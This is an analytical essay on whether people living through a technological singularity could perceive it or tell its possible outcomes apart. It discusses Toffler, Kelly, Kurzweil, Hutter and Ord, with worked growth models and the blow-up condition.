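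Toffler's evidence included economic growth of 5 to 10% a year in advanced countries and the rising speed of transport, from trains at 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to space capsules at 18,000. The futurist Andrew Curry reviewed this evidence in Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020). By then, growth in the richer countries had slowed, and the expected era of supersonic travel had never arrived. Curry judged that 1970 was almost the last moment when anyone could have made such claims about growth. Toffler had admitted that there was "no absolute way to measure change", and then relied on widespread agreement among scholars that many social processes were speeding up, which Curry considered circular. Curry added that the claim that society is speeding up is one of the oldest in cultural history and goes back at least to the Romans.

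Despite this, people still use the idea of future shock. In *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, Colvin (2017) described it as arguably the predominant force in society, 47 years after the book came out. Gioia argued in 2023 that the opposite had happened, with devices numbing people instead of shocking them. One of his readers replied that people in shock feel numb. The reader has a point, but if agitation and apathy both count as symptoms of future shock, it is hard to imagine a society that doesn't have it.

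The alarm such a threshold raises often describes people's difficulties accurately. Adams was right about physics, and no doubt many of Toffler's readers did feel overwhelmed. But the alarm has a poor record as a warning of an imminent break in history. Adams himself conceded that people in every age had complained that nature "hurried and hustled" them. If people complain at much the same rate whether or not a break is coming, their complaints are not evidence for or against one.

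People also miss real changes. Writing for VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley defines the industrial revolution by exponential growth, with output doubling every half-century or less. The best-informed people of the time, including the economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, dismissed such growth as impossible. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economic historian Douglass North lists their errors. Ricardo expected rising rents to absorb any gain in productivity, but the share of rents in national income fell by half in the following decades. Malthus expected population growth to hold wages near subsistence, but real wages rose dramatically. North adds that some contemporaries, such as Friedrich Engels, did notice that things were changing.

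The economists' mistake is easier to forgive given how slow growth was. Doubling in fifty years means growing about 1.4% a year, which a single bad harvest could hide. Although this was below any plausible human-pace threshold and the economists understood the machines around them fairly well, they still couldn't see where things were going.

### The curve with no special point

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks any alarm about a singularity will be false, because the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer. He argued this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he posted on his blog, The Technium, in 2006 and again in 2026. The essay contains two arguments that need separate answers, one about exponential curves and one about what people can perceive.

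An exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity grows at a steady rate g, it is multiplied by e^(gs) over any period of s years, so moving along the curve has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis. On any chart that ends today, with today's level at the top, the latest doubling fills the upper half, and the same would have been true a hundred years ago. Philip Winston, whose drawings Kelly added to the essay, drew a curve that seems to go vertical in thirty years. If the chart is extended by another ten years, the stretch that seemed vertical looks flat, and a new stretch at the end seems vertical instead.

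For the same reason, the "knee" that Kurzweil sees in exponential growth moves with the chart's scale. The physicist Theodore Modis, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), tried to find the knee in world population. If the population explosion began around 1950, the knee came at 28% of his forecast ceiling of 9 billion. Some historians date the explosion in the West to the middle of the seventeenth century, which puts the knee at 8%. The two dates are three centuries apart, and both come from judging by eye where a chart gets steep.

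In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman partly accepts the argument about curves. He writes, in a passage that TechRadar quotes, that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Yet he opens the essay by announcing that "we are past the event horizon". The shape of the curve can't support that claim, though he may have had other grounds for it.

Kelly's argument is mathematically correct, but it only covers exponentials. A logistic curve has a midpoint and a ceiling, as Modis points out. A hyperbolic curve has a vertical asymptote that lies 1/(εg) years away however one draws the chart. To dismiss the singularity on Kelly's grounds, an observer must already know that growth is exponential, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

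### The argument over the log-log chart

Kelly's main exhibit was a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots major events in the history of life and technology. One axis gives how long ago each event happened and the other gives the wait until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which in Kelly's telling stopped about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, continued the line, and it suggested that the singularity was happening now. Kelly claimed that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and reached the same conclusion about his own time. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the argument survives him.)

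Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a straight line can be extended only when time is on a linear scale and the other axis is logarithmic, and even then only if the technology can support further growth. He is right. On a logarithmic scale of years ago, equal steps go from 1,000 years to 100, 10, 1 and then a tenth of a year. The present is infinitely far along the axis, so a line that keeps falling will always show events crowding together "now".

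The correction also means Kurzweil can't use the chart to date a singularity, because he says its only point is that evolution and technology have accelerated.

Kelly's claim about Franklin holds only if Franklin would have added milestones from his own recent past. Suppose that milestones do converge on the year 2000, and that the time left halves with each one: 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and so on. Someone in 2000 finds that each gap is half as long as the time since it began, which gives a straight line. Someone in 1800 finds gaps of 800, 400 and 200 years that began 1,400, 600 and 200 years ago, and those points curve away from a straight line. To straighten it, Franklin would have had to add recent events such as the steam engine and perhaps the lightning rod. He might well have done so, since people tend to give recent events more weight. But then the illusion comes from how people choose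 events as well as how they draw charts.

### A human yardstick

Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. His main answer was that the effects of growth still depend on its scale. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 80 million nodes, also in three doublings. This later growth changed the world, even though the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart.

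This answer works because it uses something outside the curve. The world's population had barely changed by comparison while the network grew a thousandfold. A fixed human quantity, such as population size, the length of a life or the time it takes to learn a trade, can pick out a point on a curve that has no distinctive point of its own. Kurzweil uses the length of a human generation this way. He argues that scientists could reasonably ignore whatever lay beyond the current generation of technology when that generation outlasted a human one, but that it now lasts only a few years.

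Toffler quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding making a similar comparison: "I was born in the middle of human history, to date, roughly." Boulding meant that about as much had happened since his birth as in all the time before it. If the total of something has grown exponentially for long enough, half of it dates from the latest doubling time. That midpoint lay about 900 years in the past at Hanson's rate for the farming era, but it lies well within a lifetime in an industrial economy. Boulding had noticed a real change, but it happened only once. People born decades after him can say the same about themselves, so they cannot use the midpoint to tell whether anything new is going on.

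A measure of whether people can keep up also has to specify whether their limit is an amount of change per year or a percentage. In exponential growth, the amount added each year keeps rising while the percentage stays constant. People who can absorb only a fixed amount a year will therefore fall behind at a definite date, while people who can absorb a fixed percentage will either always cope or never cope. Kurzweil's example assumes that ten million new nodes are harder to absorb than ten thousand. That seems right for a society that has to police a network, but it may not be for an engineer who deals with one node at a time.

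### When people improve too

The point at which people fall behind also moves if they get better at keeping up. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, hoped that intelligence amplification, the use of computers or biology to strengthen human minds, might let researchers keep up as events slid towards a runaway. It might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thoughtful control.

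How much this helps depends on the growth curve. The exponential and hyperbolic curves from the earlier table both start at level 1 with a growth rate of 0.1 a year. In this example, people can at first follow one unit of change a year, and their capacity then grows exponentially at the rate in the left-hand column.

| Growth rate of human capacity | Exponential change outpaces them after | Hyperbolic change (ε = 1) outpaces them after |
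|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.05 | 46 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.09 | 230 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1 | never | 7.9 years |

Augmentation can postpone the threshold for centuries or remove it if change is exponential, but the same effort delays it by about thirteen months if change is hyperbolic. People could keep up for longer only if their own capacity also grew hyperbolically, and they would then have become part of the explosion.

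Kurzweil wrote that change would appear to rupture the fabric of history from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". He expected everyone else to have merged with the technology. On this view, two neighbours, one enhanced and one not, could disagree about whether a singularity was taking place, and both could be right by their own standards.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter doubts that people could merge with technology and remain people for long. He argues that a biological brain has a bounded capacity, however good its connection to a computer. If an augmented mind's intelligence explodes, the growth takes place in the artificial part, which gradually makes the brain superfluous. The augmented person either falls behind or becomes, in effect, a piece of software, which may keep up, but it is debatable whether it is still the same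 person.

### Whether anyone can notice a transition from within

Kelly gave more weight to his argument about perception. He holds that people cannot perceive a great technological transition from inside it, because they can recognize a new level only after reaching it. In his analogy, the growth of a mind would seem to a neuron like a slow gathering of more neurons. He suggests that language and writing were singularities of a sort, and that the people who acquired them did not notice.

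This is hard to reconcile with the argument about curves, because if no point on the curve is special, there is no transition for people to miss. When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition doesn't depend on the rate of change. The rules can shift abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, just as water that warms by one degree a minute still boils at a particular moment. Kelly's new introduction says that the singularity never comes, but he replied that the reader was right, that he had conflated the two ideas, and that a phase transition could come "any day now".

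The evidence that transitions are imperceptible is mixed. Nobody knows what the first speakers noticed, so the caveman example isn't evidence. The industrial revolution is a better case. Smith and Ricardo missed that transition, but Engels noticed at least part of it. Adams thought that society had moved from one phase to the next "without fairly realizing what had happened", but he also thought that physicists' consternation at the discovery of radium marked the latest change of direction. Kelly cites the technology investor Esther Dyson, who compared the singularity to waking up because dreamers are unaware that they could wake, but some dreamers do know that they are dreaming. People living through a transition seem to be unreliable witnesses to it, which is a weaker claim than Kelly's that it is "completely imperceptible" to them.

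How long the takeoff lasts must matter too. Vinge thought a soft takeoff would last years, and people might argue about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. People could hardly miss its effects, although they might not know the cause.

How sudden a change seems depends partly on the observer's position. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers had watched it improve step by step, but to the public it seemed to reach the top level in a single day.

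### Insiders, outsiders and historians

Hutter went furthest in distinguishing observers inside a singularity from those outside it. He imagined a society of software minds on computers that keep getting faster. He called these minds insiders and biological humans who watch at ordinary human speed outsiders.

If extra computing power sped up a whole virtual world evenly, the people inside could not tell, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts would all speed up together. They would notice only if they could see the physical world, where humans would seem to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, it would become infinite at a finite date on the human calendar. The people inside would live through an endless future before that date, and life would feel ordinary to them while the outside world seemed to slow to a halt.

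This result depends on minds and their surroundings speeding up equally. If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think but less new information for each thought, and they would presumably notice. Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures and expects an actual virtual world to contain both faster and slower minds. The slower ones might find that they could no longer keep up either.

The outsiders have a harder time. At first they can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Suppose that the virtual world starts at human speed and doubles its speed every year, and that the outsiders replay all of it at a pace they can follow. After ten years they will be watching events from three years in, and after a century, events from a little over six years in.

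Eventually the outsiders' equipment will be too slow to record the details, and they will be able to monitor only coarse statistical or thermal properties. Hutter adds that a society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. He doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. They might take it for an interesting physical phenomenon, like a black hole seen from a safe distance.

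The conclusion seems too strong in some cases. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, the insiders would differ from outsiders only in speed, and outsiders could understand a slow-motion replay. Hutter thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out. Outsiders would also see more than noise if the computers expanded by consuming more and more matter. Hutter expects outsiders to end up competing with the machines for resources and losing, and they would at least know that this was happening.

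Hutter's terms can mislead, because his outsiders are outside the machines but still live through the change. An inside observer, in the sense that matters here, is anyone who lives through the change with only the evidence available at the time, which includes both of Hutter's groups. A more useful division is between the unaugmented bystander, the participant and the later historian.

The unaugmented bystander is what Hutter calls an outsider and Adams calls a "mere by-stander". Bystanders see the effects of change, such as new products, lost jobs and power stations, but cannot follow how it happens. Because their own abilities stay the same, they can measure change against them, but it soon becomes too great to measure this way.

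A participant might be a software mind, an augmented researcher or an engineer at a company like OpenAI. Participants see much more of the work than outsiders do, but their sense of what is normal may shift as the technology advances, so that even very fast change can feel routine. Altman wrote in 2025 that being close to superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". That could be because little had changed or because he had got used to the change.

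Unlike the other two observers, the later historian knows what happened next, and Kelly would leave the verdict to this observer alone. But historians disagree about where transitions begin, and they must also be able to understand the records. Under a level cap, change eventually slows enough for a human historian to begin to catch up. That never happens under a speed cap set above the human pace. An unaugmented historian would then face the same growing backlog as Hutter's outsiders, so a machine would probably have to write any history.

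## The argument that the outcomes look the same from inside

When Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, he also predicted how it would go. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, quote him as expecting it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". They think he is wrong that it has begun, but suppose he is right. If the singularity is a period of change that people can't follow, it isn't obvious how anybody inside it could know where it was heading. The argument that nobody could runs as follows:

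1. The singularity begins when change passes the human-pace threshold.
2. Displacement, capped change and asymptotic approach all take change past that threshold.
3. People cannot tell speeds above the threshold apart.
4. Inside observers have no other evidence about which outcome they are in.
5. Therefore, inside observers cannot tell which outcome they are in.

### Where the argument comes from

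Nobody seems to have published the whole argument before, although a longer search might find an earlier version. Premises 2 and 4 and the step to the conclusion are a reconstruction. The other two premises, which are older, are that the singularity starts where people fall behind and that everything faster looks the same to them.

The closest published version of those two is in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He wrote that progress would become so fast that it would "rupture our ability to follow it", and that technology would then appear "to be growing at infinite speed", although its growth rate would stay finite. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and as fast as today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Once they were a million times as intelligent and as fast, an hour would bring a century of progress, nearly 900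 times the earlier pace. If premise 3 is true, an unenhanced person watching from outside could not tell the two paces apart.

Change can be too fast to follow without being infinitely fast, so the argument doesn't need an infinity. Kurzweil's comparison with a black hole's event horizon illustrates this. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that densities there are "merely large enough" to make it difficult to see in from outside. The physics is loose, since a very large black hole can have a lower average density than water. Kurzweil himself did not conclude that the outcomes would look alike, because he thought people could still reason about life after the singularity.

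Alexander Chislenko came closer in 1998 to the conclusion that the outcomes look the same from inside. He thought most people already found the future unpredictable. He expected the coming mixture of smarter people and smarter machines to be about as confusing to them as the present, and merely to change faster or slower depending on what they measured. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer.

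In February 2026, a commenter in an online discussion of Kelly's essay put premise 3 more bluntly, writing that progress is equivalent to infinite progress once humanity can no longer collectively process it. Another participant agreed that change could never be infinitely fast but thought it would amount to a discontinuity from our point of view. Neither argued that the outcomes would be hard to tell apart. The first commenter listed an S-curve, steady linear progress and a dark age as alternatives to the singularity, whereas premise 2 treats capped change as something that could be happening during it.

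Kelly's own claim on The Technium, that people can't perceive a transition from within, also differs from Premise 1. Under Premise 1, people could notice that they have fallen behind but couldn't see how far.

### Human pace as a limit on measurement

In statistics, this kind of ignorance results from a censored observation, which shows that a value is above a limit but not how far above. For example, a bathroom scale that goes up to 150 kilograms gives the same reading for someone who weighs 160 as for someone who weighs 200. The reading still rules out every weight below 150.

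Premise 3 treats people as a scale of this sort for the speed of change. Let h stand for the human-pace threshold, expressed as a growth rate. At each date t, an inside observer records

- the growth rate g(t), if it is below h
- "above h", if it is h or more.

Two outcomes are observationally indistinguishable up to a given date if they lead to the same record at every date until then. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the consequence:

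new odds = old odds × (probability of the record under one outcome / probability of the record under the other)

If the record is equally probable under both outcomes, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds do not change. An observer who gave capped change a 90% chance before the threshold should still give it 90% afterwards, rather than moving to 50%.

The human sense of progress may have a lower limit too. Sandberg describes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which people are less sensitive to differences between machines when those machines are below the human level than when they are near it. Machine intelligence could improve steadily for years while people noticed little progress, then seem to leap when it entered the narrow human range. If people also can't judge differences far above the human level, they can measure progress only near that level. This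 makes premise 3 more plausible, although the sketch is about levels of intelligence and the premise is about speed.

People could also misjudge speed because they get used to it. Kurzweil wrote that it is human nature to adapt to a changing pace, so that whatever has happened lately seems normal. But adaptation would not support premise 3, which requires that people be unable to measure speed beyond some limit. Someone who has adapted to the current speed can still notice when it changes. Under a speed cap on g, the growth rate would eventually settle and life would feel normal again, while on the way to an asymptote people would have to keep adapting. An adapting observer could therefore distinguish the two.

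The argument also requires that people above the threshold have no sense at all of whether change is speeding up, because a group can combine many weak guesses into a more reliable one. Suppose each person guesses correctly 55% of the time. If 1,000 of them guess independently and take a vote, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. In practice they would share many of their mistakes, which would make the vote less reliable.

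### A worked example

Suppose that technology starts at level 1 with a growth rate of 0.7 a year, roughly a doubling a year, and that the growth exponent ε is 0.5:

dA/dt = 0.7A^1.5

The growth rate then doubles every time the level quadruples. Suppose also that people can follow growth rates up to 2.8 a year, at which the level doubles about every three months.

The growth time, 1/g, starts at 1.43 years and shrinks by half a year every year, because ε is 0.5. After (1.43 − 0.36)/0.5 = 2.14 years, it reaches its threshold value of 1/2.8 = 0.36 years. The growth rate has quadrupled by then, so the level is 4² = 16. The growth time reaches zero after 1.43/0.5 = 2.86 years, when the formula becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the time growth takes to reach any level, and it produces the same times.

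Under a speed cap at g = 5.6, technology follows the same curve until year 2.5, when it reaches level 64, and then grows exponentially forever, doubling about every 45 days. Ord considers a cap like this particularly likely because he thinks each round of AI redesign probably has some minimum length. If every round doubled the level and none could take less than 45 days, growth would settle at about this rate.

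Ord expects the level to saturate eventually as well. To add a level cap of 10,000, let growth from year 2.5 onwards follow

dA/dt = 5.6A(1 − A/10,000)

The table gives the growth rate on each path and what the observer records.

| Year | Asymptotic approach | Speed cap | Level cap | Observer's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
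| 2.14 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | above 2.8 from now on |
| 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | above 2.8 |
| 2.8 | 35 | 5.6 | 5.4 | above 2.8 |
| 2.86 | infinite | 5.6 | 5.3 | above 2.8 |
| 3 | no value | 5.6 | 5.1 | above 2.8 under either cap |
| 3.5 | no value | 5.6 | 2.0 | above 2.8 under the speed cap, 2.0 under the level cap |
| 4 | no value | 5.6 | 0.2 | above 2.8 under the speed cap, 0.2 under the level cap |

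From year 2.14 to year 2.5, the observer can't measure the growth rate, but the two paths are still the same curve, so there is no difference to detect. The paths differ from year 2.5 to year 2.86, but the observer's record is the same on both. In year 2.8, for example, technology stands at level 2,500 on the asymptotic path and about 340 under the speed cap. The threshold therefore hides a difference between these two paths for a little over four months.

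The level cap becomes visible later. Growth slows to 2.8 in year 3.4, when technology reaches half its ceiling, and by year 4 it is slower than it was at the start. The observer can measure this decline. A temporary slump would look much the same at first, but a long slowdown would be good evidence of a ceiling. At this pace, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the slowdown by about five months.

Even if growth doesn't slow, the observer can use the record to rule out low ceilings. Suppose that in year 5 the observer has recorded "above 2.8" ever since year 2.14. Even at exactly 2.8 a year, technology would have grown about 3,000-fold in that time, from level 16 to level 48,000, so the observer can rule out any ceiling below 48,000. Under the speed cap the true level is about 77 million, so 48,000 is a valid minimum but far too low as an estimate.

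These results depend on whether people's ability to follow change is limited by its percentage rate or its absolute amount. If the cap limits the speed dA/dt instead of the growth rate, technology gains at most 358 units a year after year 2.5. Its growth rate drops below 2.8 again about nine weeks later, when technology reaches level 128. An observer who can follow a certain percentage of change would soon catch up and learn that there was a cap. Someone who can follow only a fixed amount of change, say the 45 units a year that technology was gaining when it passed the threshold, would never catch up or learn about the cap.

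The table doesn't need a column for displacement, because machines could take over all the research in year 2.3 on any of the three paths without changing any of the growth rates.

The blow-up date offers another possible test. The formula for the asymptotic path has no value by year 3, so if an observer knows the formula exactly and is still recording "above 2.8" then, it must be wrong. This test is weaker if growth depends partly on chance. Li and colleagues model growth as a series of improvements that arrive at random times, more often as the level rises. If each improvement doubles the level and ε is 0.5, the standard deviation of the time left is always about 41% of the expected time left, even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model and sees every improvement. At the threshold, an expected wait of 8.6 months would have a standard deviation of about three and a half months,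 so still recording in year 3, less than two months after the expected date, would be weak evidence against the formula. If each improvement were 5%, the standard deviation would fall to 11% of the expected time left, and the same delay would be much stronger evidence.

Raising the threshold shortens the blind period but doesn't remove it. On the asymptotic path, the time from the threshold to the blow-up date is 1/(εh). A society that could follow change ten times as fast, up to a growth rate of 28, would still lose track of it 26 days before the blow-up date.

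### Whether the conclusion follows

The example shows that the conclusion needs a time limit. Premise 3 applies only to speeds above the threshold, and under a level cap, the speed of change doesn't stay above the threshold. People might be unable to recognize a level cap in year 3 but easily recognize it in year 4. One could reply that, by premise 1, the singularity is over by year 4, so nobody recognized the cap during the singularity. That reply keeps the conclusion true as worded, but people who lived through the singularity would still learn which outcome they had been in.

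The argument must also use "keeping up" in the same sense throughout. Premise 3 requires a limit on measuring speed, whereas many definitions of the singularity refer to a limit on prediction. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher that has a prediction horizon without any acceleration. Supply and demand take turns setting a price and a quantity, and for some supply and demand curves the results are chaotic. If small errors doubled every round, an error of 0.1% would ruin a forecast after ten rounds. A trader in this market can't predict next month's price but can still read today's. So if the singularity begins when people lose the ability to predict, they may still be able to measure.

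Premise 2 is true only of some versions of each outcome. If speed were capped at g = 2, change would never pass the threshold in the example, and by premise 1 no singularity would occur. Observers who know they are in a singularity therefore already know that any speed cap is higher than that. Displacement doesn't have to be fast either. Premise 2 should be that each outcome *can* take change past the threshold.

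With these repairs, the premises support the narrower conclusion that, while change stays above the human-pace threshold, its speed doesn't help inside observers decide between outcomes that all keep it there. This follows from premise 3 alone. The claim that observers cannot tell at all also requires premise 4, that they have no other evidence. If they do have other evidence, being unable to use speed isn't much of an obstacle.

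Premise 4 has some support. Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can either support or dispute prediction-horizon models. Ord goes further, concluding that even accurate measurements of growth rates can "neither rule out nor confirm" that an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about unmeasured levels. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on how the growth rate responds to the level across its whole range, and measurements cover only part of that range. But Ord still counts such measurements as limited evidence, and premise 4 rules out even that.

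Observers might also have relevant knowledge beforehand. If the laws of physics rule out infinite computing power, they can reject a literal infinity without measuring anything. The argument therefore applies only to what people can learn by observation during the singularity. Someone with good theoretical reasons to expect one outcome can keep expecting it, so Altman can remain optimistic if his reasons are good.

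Critics can object to each of the premises or to the inference:

| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| The singularity is the arrival of superhuman minds, or a literal infinity, and not a loss of pace | Premise 1 |
| There is no single threshold, because people differ and can improve | Premise 1 |
| Machines can displace people slowly | Premise 2 |
| A cap can take hold below the threshold | Premise 2 |
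| Instruments can measure speeds that people cannot follow | Premise 3 |
| Many people's faint impressions of speed can add up to a reliable one | Premise 3 |
| Measurements from before the threshold show which curve growth was on | Premise 4 |
| Displacement leaves signs other than speed, such as who makes the decisions | Premise 4 |
| A level cap eventually brings change back below the threshold | The inference |
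| Theory can rule out an outcome that observation cannot | The inference |

### When two outcomes count as the same

Even if nobody can tell these outcomes apart, they may still differ. People easily confuse three claims: that observers can't tell the outcomes apart now, that they never will, and that the outcomes don't differ.

In year 3 of the example, observers can't distinguish the speed cap from the level cap, but six months later they can. The difference matters to someone deciding in year 3 whether to learn a new trade, because under the level cap technology will soon be changing more slowly than it did before the acceleration began.

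An observer who has only the record of speed could never distinguish some paths, such as the one where speed is capped at 5.6 and the one where it is capped at 56 from year 2.82. Growth never falls below the threshold under either cap, so the observer would keep recording "above 2.8" in both cases. Yet by year 3 technology has reached a level of about 1,050 under the lower cap and about 140 million under the higher one. If the level measured computing power, people would have more than 100,000 times as much of it under the higher cap.

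The conclusion that these two futures don't differ requires another premise, which the philosophical doctrine of verificationism would supply. In its best-known form, which the Vienna Circle of philosophers developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. On this view, if no observation could distinguish a capped singularity from an uncapped one, people who argue about which one they are in are not disagreeing about anything.

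In *Singularity: Nothing Unusual Except For Global Suicide*, the physicist Sascha Vongehr also distinguishes infinite singularities from horizon singularities. He uses a related argument to reject infinite singularities as bad science. He calls them "operationally verification transcendent", which means that no measurement could ever confirm one, though he admits that nobody could disprove one either. According to Vongehr, modern physics rejected the infinity inside a black hole in much the same way.

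Vongehr's argument applies only to a literal infinity, which no instrument can register, however fast or slow the person measuring. Displacement and capped change involve only finite quantities, so the argument doesn't show that the three outcomes are the same. Vongehr rejects horizon singularities for a reason unrelated to whether they can be verified. He argues that AI will evolve together with its environment, as everything else does, so there is no reason to expect a new kind of unpredictability. If he is right, this is a problem for anyone who defines the singularity as a loss of the ability to predict.

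A verificationist who wanted to merge all three outcomes would have to replace "no possible observation" with "no observation that people can make at the time". Most verificationists rejected this much stronger doctrine. In 1936, the verificationist A. J. Ayer gave the example of mountains on the far side of the Moon. Nobody could go and look then, but the claim that they existed had meaning because everyone knew what it would take to check. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, but it would be odd to say that the existence of the mountains became a factual matter only then.

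The same oddity arises between enhanced and unenhanced neighbours. The enhanced neighbour can follow growth rates up to 100 a year, so can tell whether the cap is at 5.6 or 56. If facts depended on what each observer could check, the cap would have a definite height for the enhanced neighbour but not for the unenhanced one. It is simpler to say that the cap has a definite height and the unenhanced neighbour doesn't know what it is.

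Even an asymptotic approach has consequences that someone could check. In year 2.8 of the example, its growth rate is 35, compared with 5.6 under the speed cap. Both numbers are finite, so a fast enough observer could tell them apart. Only the final step, from growth that has passed every limit anyone has tested to growth that has no limit, is impossible to measure, so the verificationist's case is strongest there.

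## Whether acceleration towards infinity differs from a very high limit

Few people who model growth towards infinity expect a real process to reach it. If every real process stops following the hyperbola before the blow-up date, then asymptotic approach looks like capped change with a very high cap. People who couldn't tell the two apart would only be unsure where the cap was.

That would make the argument about people living through a singularity less dramatic, but it isn't quite right, because growth can continue without any cap and still never reach infinity in a finite time.

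### The blow-up condition

Ord starts from a more general equation than dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), one in which the speed of change can be any function of the level:

dA/dt = f(A)

To climb a small step dA, technology needs a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed, or dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total time:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

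The curve has a vertical asymptote after time t* if the total is finite, and a finite value at every date if the total is infinite. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must stay above zero, since otherwise growth would stop. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test under its classical name, the Osgood condition. For hyperbolic growth, the integral equals 1/(εg), the same remaining time as in the shorter derivation.

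When f(A) is a power of A, all growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord's counterexample to the general rule is

dA/dt = A ln A

Like Moravec's equation with the plain logarithm, it gives double exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from level 2, with time in years, technology reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It never becomes infinite, because the doublings don't get shorter fast enough. The first takes 0.69 years, the second takes 0.41, and later the nth takes about 1/n of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever, whereas on a hyperbola they take a finite time.

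Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that an asymptote lies ahead. In another of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by equal steps, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes a "Type I growth explosion", in which the growth rate rises without bound as time goes to infinity, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. A Type I explosion has no limit on its level, speed or growth rate, and none of them becomes infinite at a finite date, so it is neither capped change nor an asymptotic approach.

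Growth like A ln A may be unlikely, because it occupies only a narrow range just above exponential growth. Ord can imagine a case in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. But if ideas also got harder to find, or researchers duplicated one another's work, growth could easily fall outside that range. If feedback were instantaneous, Ord would have treated this possibility as an interesting footnote.

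### Generation time

In a differential equation, every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and deploy a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He compares it to the delay in feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

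If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot become infinite by any date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. For example, if the level A starts at 1 and grows continuously at dA/dt = A², with time in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If the feedback instead arrives once a year and adds A² each time, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years, which is much faster than exponential growth.

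The same holds if the generation time can shrink but never gets below some minimum. So once feedback takes time, the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, even though such growth seemed unusual in the differential equations.

Ord proves that growth in steps has a vertical asymptote exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time (he calls this the Zeno condition), and the gains must add up to infinity. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other. Suppose the generation time falls as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, and each round multiplies the level by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but there is no asymptote because the generation times don't add up to a finite total. If the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the level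 becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it. This takes about 101 years if the first round takes a year.

The asymptote comes from rounds of improvement getting shorter rather than gains getting bigger. In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, for example, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next doubling.

Ord expects rounds of improvement to have a minimum length because of how long the actual steps take. Some take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving a model's initial training takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that software contributes only a small part of an AI system's research ability, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. This is a strong reason to doubt a literal asymptote, since the argument holds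 as long as some essential step has a minimum duration.

### A three-month delay

Li and colleagues prove a related result for the kind of equation that economists use. In their model, the AI research workforce is proportional to the quality of its software, A. If better software takes time D to deploy, today's workforce reflects the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software of today:

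dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t−D))^λ

Here λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k converts software quality into workforce. Without a delay, this is ordinary hyperbolic growth with ε = λ − β. With any fixed delay, however short, there is no blow-up. The proof divides time into blocks of length D. The past already determines the size of the workforce during the first block, so technology can grow only by a finite amount. That growth determines the workforce for the second block, so growth there is finite too, and the same argument applies to every later block. A version of the model with random improvements doesn't blow up either.

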